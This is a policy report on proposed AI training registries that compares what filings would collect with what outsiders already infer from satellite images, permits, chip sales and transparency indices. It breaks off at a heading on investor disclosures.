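# What AI Training Registries Would Tell Governments That Is Not Already Public

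## What is an AI training registry, and what would count as adding information?

An AI training registry is a government record of who is training large AI models, with what computing power and under what conditions. Developers supply the entries because the law obliges them to. China announced the earliest scheme of this family in 2021, according to Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared Chinese, European and American rules in 2024. The European Union and the United States have since written their own, and the word "registration" now covers duties that have little in common. (Software engineers also say "model registry" when they mean a company's private catalogue of its own model versions, which is a different thing.)

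### Training runs, compute and thresholds

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a model, the developer passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and corrects the parameters a little each time. A training run is one continuous effort to produce or improve a model in this way, and a large model usually goes through several. The developer starts with some small experiments, then does a big "pre-training" run that gives the model its general abilities, and then refines the result with shorter rounds of further training.

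Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, though people also use the word for the hardware that can do it. Calculation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A training run is measured in total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second. Laws use both measures, which are easy to confuse.

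The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways for a developer to work out the total. One goes through the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average share of that peak the chips reach. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

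The other way is to estimate training compute, C, from the size of the model and its training data. For a common type of language model, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train.

Governments mostly want to know what a model can do, but they count compute because that figure is easier to obtain. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas AI chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. Sellers can withhold chips, inspectors can count them, and large clusters of them draw a conspicuous amount of power. The Commission uses compute because it combines model size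 and training data size in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though it also calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability.

A reporting threshold is the level, usually of training compute, above which a developer must file. This keeps thousands of small projects out of the system. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above it carries "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, report incidents and keep it secure, as well as file a notification. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the US threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

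Whether a model crosses the compute threshold depends on which computation is counted. The Commission counts pre-training, later refinement, and the generation of private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety testing and experiments that only taught the staff something. Outsiders can see hardly any of these items separately.

### Four duties under one name

The earliest information a registry can receive is notice of a planned training run. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission says this duty can apply before training starts because developers set aside chips in advance, so they should estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run and notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold. This interpretation is guidance, and only the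 EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The notice contains little detail, since the Commission asks for the estimate, to two significant figures, and an account of how the developer reached it.

A registry of finished models, like China's, is closer to what most people imagine. Providers of algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their name, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication, so the state learns about products that are already in use. China later extended this duty to generative AI.

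A third duty is for developers to register as companies, which need not involve naming any model. Under New York State's *General Business Law Section 1428*, in force from 1 January 2027, large developers must report their names, addresses, owners and contact persons.

Governments can also require reports on computing clusters, which are sets of chips that work together as a single system. The 2023 US executive order covered any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A government can learn from a cluster report how much training the owner could do, but not whether the owner is doing any, and the owner may be renting the machines to someone else.

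Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating different registry proposals as one. An objection that defeats a register of company names may not apply to advance notice of training runs, and good arguments for advance notice don't justify collecting addresses.

### The 2023 proposal and the 2024 design

The call for a national registry goes back to July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed a threshold slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers of models above that threshold would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The companies would keep the models and data files, and the descriptions would be confidential, unlike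 entries in the public database that the draft EU law then proposed.

The proposed enforcement was more aggressive. It would be unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold. Customers would therefore ask suppliers for proof of registration, as a hospital checks a doctor's licence, and a developer that did not register would lose its market.

Hadfield and colleagues wrote that what policymakers knew about these models was "entirely a function of what the relevant companies have chosen to disclose", and that the public had no way to know who was building still more powerful ones. "Entirely" is too strong, because outsiders can infer things that nobody chose to disclose. Seven months later, Hadfield co-authored a paper with Sastry and colleagues that lists ways for governments to see more, including estimating what companies can do from public information about their compute.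 The claim also treats not knowing who is building models and not knowing what they are building as one problem, though the first is much easier to fix.

A fuller design followed in September 2024. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, with Hadfield again among the authors, turned the four items of 2023 into eleven fields:

- basic information on the organisation
- whether the model is open-source
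- number of parameters
- compute, including later rounds of training
- amount, type and provenance of training data
- a high-level description of the architecture
- general information on the hardware
- security measures
- the results of any evaluations the developer has run
- the model's functions
- how the developer monitors the model after release

A model would qualify for registration if it was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP of compute or on 10¹⁴ tokens of data, or if it had 10¹² parameters active while running. For models trained mainly on data from fields such as biology, chemical weapons or cyber-attack, 10²³ FLOP would be enough. Developers would check their entries twice a year. The details would stay confidential, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered.

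The most important design choice here is timing. McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before releasing it to the public, but not earlier in development, so the registry would never include a model that its developer kept for internal use. They argue, sensibly, that nobody can report capabilities or the compute for later refinement early in development, and that companies build many models they never release. But they acknowledge that a model can do harm before release if its parameters are stolen or its developer loses control of it during testing, and they think governments should eventually have information about development as well.

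### What the sceptics ask

Sceptics doubt that a registry would add much information, first because so few companies would have to register. McKernon and colleagues themselves say that only a handful of laboratories can build frontier models. These firms are well known. They announce their models, often with pages of test results, and their data centres appear in building permits, press reports and satellite images. An official could already name the companies training large models from memory. If the filing is due at release, the government would receive it at about the same time as the public sees the press release.

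In the 2024 design, supporters of registries concede that much of the basic company information and documentation on how to use a model is already public. They also argue against the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department had just proposed, because the reports would probably capture no additional safety-relevant information.

A careful sceptic can accept that AI companies have secrets and still argue that the facts a registry would collect are mostly not secret, or would arrive too late or in too little detail to be useful. This objection can hold for only some of the fields on a registry form.

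### Sorting the facts

To test whether a registry adds information, we therefore have to compare each item it collects with what a government could already learn from the public record. The public record means everything open to someone without legal powers, including company statements, journalism, permits, satellite images, securities filings and industry databases.

Some facts are already public, such as a company's address, and the government learns nothing new by asking for them on a form. Outsiders can estimate other facts with a known error. For example, they can roughly work out the power capacity of a data-centre site from permits and pictures of the equipment. Only the developer knows some facts, such as the date on which it plans to start its next large training run.

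How much a filing adds for the middle group depends on how its error compares with the error in outside estimates. The Commission accepts compute figures that are, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the true value; the 2024 design would have set the margin at 10%. Where outsiders can get within 30% on their own, a European notice adds little precision. The run's distance from the threshold also matters. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of three can still place a run of 10²⁷ FLOP above a threshold of 10²⁵, but it can't establish whether a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above it.

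Training compute can fall into more than one group, because it depends on several factors. In the hardware formula, the peak speed of a chip is on the manufacturer's data sheet, and an outsider may be able to estimate how many chips a site holds. How long the run lasted, how many of the chips it used and how close they ran to peak speed are internal to the company. These factors are multiplied together, so if an outsider's estimate of the duration could be off by a factor of two, the estimate of total compute could be off by at least as much.

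The same fact can also fall into different groups for different models. Anyone can count the parameters of a model that its developer has released for download, but the developer of a closed model may never disclose the number. According to McKernon and colleagues, companies rarely share details of training data and architecture because they treat both as a competitive advantage.

A filing can also add information by arriving earlier than public sources, whichever group the fact belongs to. Even if the public will be able to estimate a model's training compute after release, the figure is more useful to a government that learns it beforehand. How much more useful depends on the filing deadline, and the legal limit of two weeks can be longer than the training run itself. On 100,000 H100s, at the utilisation the Commission assumes, a run that just reaches 10²⁵ FLOP takes less than two and a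 half days. A developer that made its estimate the evening before training could finish the run before notifying and still meet the deadline. The Commission would reply that planning, and therefore the two-week period, starts well before that evening.

A filing can also be legally binding. A company that gives a wrong figure in a blog post risks embarrassment, whereas Hadfield and colleagues wanted substantial penalties for a deceptive registry entry. Even a company's address can be more useful when it comes from a filing. Ordinary company registers make a firm name an agent who is authorised to accept the legal papers that begin a lawsuit or an enforcement action. A government that found the same address in a newspaper would still have to establish whom it could serve with those papers.

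## How much can outsiders already see of AI data centres and chips?

Facts about data centres are the easiest for outsiders to check of all those a registry might collect, because the buildings are huge and stand in the open. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a free database of large AI data centres with estimates of each site's power, chips and cost. Its *Methodology* explains the steps from the first news item to the final chip count, so readers can see where errors come in.

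### From a news item to a power figure

Epoch AI learns of most sites from sources such as company announcements, newspapers, social media and other people's databases. For example, its researchers learned from the New York Times that Amazon had new data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite pictures of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for a Meta one in an Ohio business park.

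From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, except for the cooling units on its roof or around its walls, the row of backup generators along its side, and the substation that connects it to the grid. Once the researchers have the exact location, they use a series of dated pictures to see when builders cleared the land and when the roofs went on.

They also look for permits. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and American local governments typically put many of these documents online. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Since developers often install enough backup to run the whole site, adding up these capacities gives a first estimate of its peak power. This works less well for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have far less backup than they would need to run fully. Gas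 turbines require a permit too, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

The cleverest step is counting fans. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much electricity the computers can use. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that the team relies on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. The researchers took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They can read these features off a sharp satellite image and then calculate:

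IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling also removes from lights and power supplies. The researchers calculate the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies with efficient buildings, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

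Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the fan counting. In a close-up of one building, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which equals 4,396 watts, so the permit's figure converts to 211.7 MW. The estimate was off by less than 1%.

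However, this is the amount of heat the towers can remove, not the power the computers use. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. The permit confirms that the fan counting worked here, but it can't confirm the later steps.

### From power to chips

The number of chips follows from how much power each one needs:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

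The factor of 1.74 covers the other equipment that draws IT power, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The researchers then multiply the number of chips by the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet and divide by the speed of an H100 to get the site's capacity in H100-equivalents. They use the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is twice the figure in the European Commission's example because the chip works faster on shorter numbers.

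Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas, is the best-documented case. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI estimated the site's power from six sources, some of them direct reports and others its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 MW of IT power per building. Nvidia's B200 chip draws up to 1,200 watts in the servers used there, so the formula gives about 49,000 chips per building. Each chip has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, which makes about 123,000 H100-equivalents per building. The database lists 127,000 H100-equivalents for the first building. For all eight buildings, it lists 824 MW and just over a million H100-equivalents.

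In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW. That is an average of exactly 103 MW each, the same figure that Crusoe, the company developing the site, had reported earlier. The agreement between two companies in the same project makes the number more credible, but it isn't an independent test of the fan counting.

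Start dates are less certain than power capacity. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, but Oracle wrote in late April that only 200 MW was operating, about the capacity of the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 would start in late May. It had no statement from Oracle about the last two buildings, which make up a quarter of the campus's listed capacity, so it assumed they would take as long to finish as Building 3 had.

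Forecasts are even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published when the database opened, forecast that Abilene would pass one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, and the seventh is now estimated for 1 November.

### Accuracy and coverage

Judging by product specifications alone, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, since the same equipment can run at different operating points, but it has done better in practice. Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure, and Epoch AI believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The researchers tuned the model on the same reference data, so these figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy. At a Microsoft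 site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

A factor of 1.4 is not much worse than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in a developer's own figure for training compute. But compute also depends on which chips use the power, and inferring the chips can add a larger error. The first three buildings at Omaha each have 79 MW of IT power, yet Epoch AI estimates their capacity at about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates differ because nobody outside Google has seen what is in the racks, so Epoch AI assumes that each building holds the chip types Google was receiving shortly before it opened. If Google had put older chips in the third building, the estimate could be more than double the true figure, even with the power exactly right. A filing that named the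 chip model would remove this error.

Coverage of AI data centres has grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier attempt to list the world's AI machines, captured only 10 to 20% of them. Its coverage was also very uneven, including about half of Meta's computing performance and none of Apple's. In November 2025, Epoch AI's new database covered 13 American sites, with about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. A year later it covered 99 sites. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

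This growth makes a register of large clusters less useful than it would have been a year earlier. Epoch AI mostly looks for the biggest sites first, so a rule that covers only giant clusters, like the American one with its threshold of roughly 100,000 H100s, would often produce entries for sites already in a free database. The filings wouldn't necessarily arrive sooner, either. Builders began clearing land at Abilene sixteen months before the first building went into operation, and anyone could watch online. To add much, a register would have to cover smaller sites or require information that can't be seen from outside.

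A supporter of registration might caution, with some justification, against relying too heavily on this database. It depends on a non-profit's funding, on local governments that publish permits, and on buildings whose cooling equipment is visible from above. A legal duty to report depends on none of these. The estimate of how much of the world's AI compute the database lacks also has a very wide range, from a fifth to 70%.

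### When announcements, permits and pictures disagree

Satellite pictures can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the two at a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a picture from the day before supports this. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture taken eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

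A government that relied on the first announcement would have been wrong by more than a year. A filing could be wrong in the same way if the developer copied an optimistic schedule into it.

The second case is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, 8 MW and 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the second, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which the utility confirmed in an announcement. Epoch AI's cooling model was less precise, giving a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

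According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 in the spring of 2025. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image showed 12 in October. Satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines in the spring, but the discovery depended on someone suspecting a problem and paying for a flight to photograph the site.

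The permit for Colossus 2, the company's newer and larger site, would have been just as misleading. In March 2026 Mississippi allowed the company to build 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls, which together should emit about 47 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured the site's actual emissions with a NASA satellite instrument that scans the country every hour. Emissions averaged about 870 kilograms an hour from March to mid-August, some 19 times the expected level. The permanent turbines were late, and the company was still running temporary ones, most without pollution controls.

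The method also gives some idea of activity, which ordinary pictures rarely do. Gauld and colleagues found that emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, so the company was probably running only some of them at first. But the method works only because the turbines pollute so heavily, and the satellite would have detected nothing if emissions had been at the permitted level.

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two AI hardware policy researchers, argued that it is hard to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists study accepts that cameras cannot see chips through a roof, but argues that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The study is not wholly independent of Epoch AI, because its author helped annotate the images in Epoch's database.

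The later evidence mostly supports the reply on power capacity, since accuracy to within a factor of 1.4 is enough for many purposes. Heim and Pilz are still right about chip types, which Epoch AI infers from sales and ownership data. They are also largely right about consumption, because sites in the database typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, and a picture of the cooling towers won't show how heavily the machines are being used on a given day.

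Thermal cameras may help outsiders find working data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips inside run constantly. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal pictures at a resolution of 3.5 metres. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can show which data centres run AI and which do other work.

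### Outside the United States

Cooling equipment sometimes hints at what kind of work a data centre does. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) noticed that the buildings in the north zone had far fewer cooling towers. Because AI servers run very hot, they concluded that these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them, leaving four buildings with a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW.

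Three of the four appeared to be running. In one image, coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans showed that they were turning, and in another, what looked like water vapour hung over a tower. Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming a lag of four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

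Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on thin evidence for how many of the site's racks are in use. It multiplies the buildings' capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole surrounding district. If Huawei uses a larger or smaller share of its racks than its neighbours do, the estimate will be wrong, and photographs won't reveal the error.

Still, a rough estimate can be enough to answer a large question. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI now estimates Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and even the upper end of the interval for Horinger is less than a tenth of that. An American official can learn a good deal about whether China has a site to rival the largest American one from these estimates of Horinger, which no American register would cover.

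Horinger is a prominent campus, but the public record for foreign data centres in general is much poorer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the US, collected from news reports, government announcements and industry sources up to the third quarter of 2024. The researchers could not identify the operating company for 53% of the projects, which represented 36% of the investment. Most projects had no public chip count, so the researchers used investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity. They also warn that some governments deliberately under-report, which leaves gaps, especially in China.

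### Industry databases and chip sales

A government can also buy information. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a model of the data centre industry that draws on satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. That price is a serious obstacle for volunteers, but a ministry could easily afford it.

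Commercial databases save their customers the work of searching, but they don't necessarily offer a new kind of evidence. Cleanview, for example, has a detailed account of the gas turbines at Abilene, including the models and their initial capacity of 360 MW. It took the capacity from permit documents and the construction dates from satellite images, both of which Epoch AI also uses.

Directories that rely on companies for details are less helpful. Data Center Map's entry for the Abilene campus, *Stargate Site 1*, dates from the construction period. It gives a street address and a capacity of 200 MW, less than a quarter of the campus's current IT power. The sections on power, security and building contain only a note that OpenAI supplied no data. A compulsory form would at least get companies to provide those details.

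Researchers can also start from the chips. A few manufacturers make nearly all of them, so researchers can estimate total sales and then divide them among buyers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on Epoch AI's figures, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.1 million are in the Chinese total without a named owner, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds a database of chip imports, which uses customs records to estimate how many chips each country has.

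Chip ownership is much better documented than location. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the same 20.2 million chips to specific buildings. A government may know that a company has bought half a million chips without knowing which buildings they are in, or whether they work together as one cluster.

### What stays hidden

Small sites are the most obvious gap in what outsiders can see. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site a tenth as large has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that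 size and missed all four below it.

It is also easier to recognise a data centre in a satellite image than to know where to look for one. The Federation of American Scientists study, which focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, warns that analysts may be unable to find even these without already knowing where they are. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 MW and that these could together hold a significant amount of compute.

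The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard building design, which has no obvious fans on the outside. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter, so this gap in what outsiders can see may shrink without any law.

Some local authorities in America publish data centre permits and others don't, and rules vary even more abroad. Without permits, outsiders can still measure what has been built, but they can see little of what the owner plans to build next. A national register could help by collecting the same information everywhere.

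The most important gap in public knowledge is who uses the machines. AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular data centre is often secret. Its researchers know that OpenAI uses Abilene because the companies have publicised it. They list Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha but mark this as "speculative", and they name no user for Horinger.

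The company behind a planned expansion can also change. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Microsoft has since joined Crusoe to develop the adjacent 900 MW site. The buildings would look much the same from orbit whichever company rented them, and it is equally hard to tell from the outside whether the tenant is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

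ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press article relaying a South China Morning Post story, puts the computing power that China rents from foreign clouds at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100-equivalents matches the computing power of the whole Abilene campus, or twelve times that of Horinger. The figure is a shaky estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that the true amount is unknown and that no cloud provider is known to share it with the public or the US government.

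Better satellites would not reveal who uses a data centre's computing power, because that evidence is in contracts and customer accounts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" rule requiring cloud companies to establish who their customers are, as banks do. A register that recorded only the owners of data centres would not identify those customers.

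Such a rule could also apply outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operate only 18% of the foreign projects in their collection, but 48% by value. The US government could in principle require those companies to report on their tenants abroad. No operator could be identified for 36% of the investment, so the government would first have to find out who runs those projects.

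## How much can outsiders tell about training runs and unreleased models?

Outsiders find it much harder to establish the size of a training run than the size of the data centre that hosts it. To estimate its size, they need figures that only the developer has, and the leading developers have stopped publishing most of them.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Besides its data centre database, Epoch AI has a database of notable AI models, and its *Estimation* explains how its researchers work out each model's training compute. They use the developer's reported total if there is one, and otherwise prefer to calculate it from the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

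In the formula for language models, 6 × P × D, the 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on each token. Passing the token through the network takes about 2, and working out how to correct the parameters takes another 4. Each additional pass through the data adds the same amount of compute. Some models contain parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token, so only the parameters in use count. An outsider who knows such a model's total size, but not how many parameters it uses per token, can overestimate the compute several times over.

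The alternative is the hardware formula, which starts from the chips and their running time. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's older V100 chips for one day. Epoch AI's researchers had to assume the number format, which puts the peak speed at 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

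2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Guessing the utilisation adds little error to an estimate of training compute, because large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak speed. Guessing the chip count or duration adds much more, because the plausible range is far wider.

If the developer has published none of these figures, the researchers can turn to test results as a last resort. They fit a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for models whose compute they know, then use the curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. But some developers get far more out of their resources than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Epoch AI tries to compare only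 models of similar efficiency, but efficiency is hard to judge when the developer keeps its training methods secret.

### What developers still publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) checked whether 13 developers disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main model, including most of the inputs to these calculations. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run used. Both also disclosed the size of their training data, as did Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. DeepSeek also disclosed what hardware it used and how long the run took, which is most of what the chip-based method needs. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine questions about compute.

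The index's researchers compared these scores with Epoch AI's estimates and found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute were also the most secretive. IBM, the most open company, put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, which is very small by industry standards. The companies that already disclose the information a registry would require are mostly not the ones that governments worry about.

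A more thorough search of public sources seems unlikely to turn up many of the missing figures. For six companies that did not submit their own reports, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers used an AI agent as well as human searchers. The agent found plenty that the humans had missed about how companies distribute and monitor their models, but at most one extra item per company on training data, compute and methods.

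These scores are for models from the spring of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, but companies don't seem to have become more open since. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. The share of companies approached that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

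The index suggests that companies are secretive because copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data and because they may regard compute as a competitive advantage. A confidential register would largely address the second concern, since competitors wouldn't see the entries. But IBM received every point available for disclosure about training inputs, so companies can publish this information if they choose to.

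### How wide the error is

Epoch AI labels each entry in its model database with one of three levels of confidence, which correspond to 90% intervals. Applied to a run that its researchers estimate at exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, the US threshold of 2023, they look like this:

| Label | Typical basis | Error factor | Range for an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Developer reported the inputs, or only utilisation is missing | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
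| Likely | An important detail is ambiguous | 10 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | Researchers infer training time and hardware from plausible ranges | 31 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The label reflects whichever of a model's size, data and compute is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests. But the compute estimate for GPT-4 is speculative, because the training duration and hardware come from second-hand reports.

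These errors are far larger than the factor of 1.4 for a data centre's power. For a secretive developer's training run, a filing accurate to 30% would replace an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 10 or 31. Training compute is probably the technical field on a registry form where a truthful answer would improve most on the public record.

The government needs that much precision only for runs near a threshold. If a speculative estimate is above about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the run almost certainly exceeded the European threshold of 10²⁵, and an official can write to the developer without waiting for it to file a form. For the American threshold, the estimate would have to be above about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

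Stanford HAI is more optimistic and treats training compute as something outsiders can estimate independently, even as developers disclose less. That's reasonable for long-term trends, where errors in different directions partly cancel out. But its researchers concede that they can't fully substantiate recent comparisons between American and Chinese models, because the American developers haven't reported their compute.

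All of these methods also start from a model the outsider knows about, so an outsider can't use them on a run whose existence is secret, except by starting from the data centre.

### Why a visible site does not reveal its runs

Even at Stargate Abilene, outsiders know the capacity but not the runs. Taking Epoch AI's figure of 1.019 million H100-equivalents and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the whole campus would perform:

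1,019,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 6.05 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

A training run using the whole campus would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under five hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 1.9 days. In 90 days, the campus could complete 47 consecutive runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, complete a single run of 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or train nothing and only answer ChatGPT users' questions. A run using all of the larger Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 1.3 days, and 68 such runs would fit into 90 days.

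These figures are on the high side because they assume the chips run at their 8-bit speed. A developer that trained with 16-bit numbers could complete only about 23 runs at Abilene. The calculation also treats the campus as one machine, but Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre even if they are not networked together.

Even if OpenAI said publicly that it used Abilene only for research, outsiders couldn't work out the size of its next model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6% went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, other research and unreleased models. If OpenAI divided Abilene's time in the same way, 90 days would yield about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of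 final training, a tenth of the maximum. That conversion is rough, because the 9.6% is a share of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

Outsiders can use site data to estimate the most computation a site could have performed, which lets them rule out some training runs. On the same assumptions, Huawei's campus at Horinger, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, could perform at most 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or 6.5 × 10²⁶ at the top of Epoch AI's range for the site. An American official can therefore be fairly confident that nobody has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP there in three months. The largest American sites could perform so much computation that this method rules out almost nothing.

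### What companies tell investors

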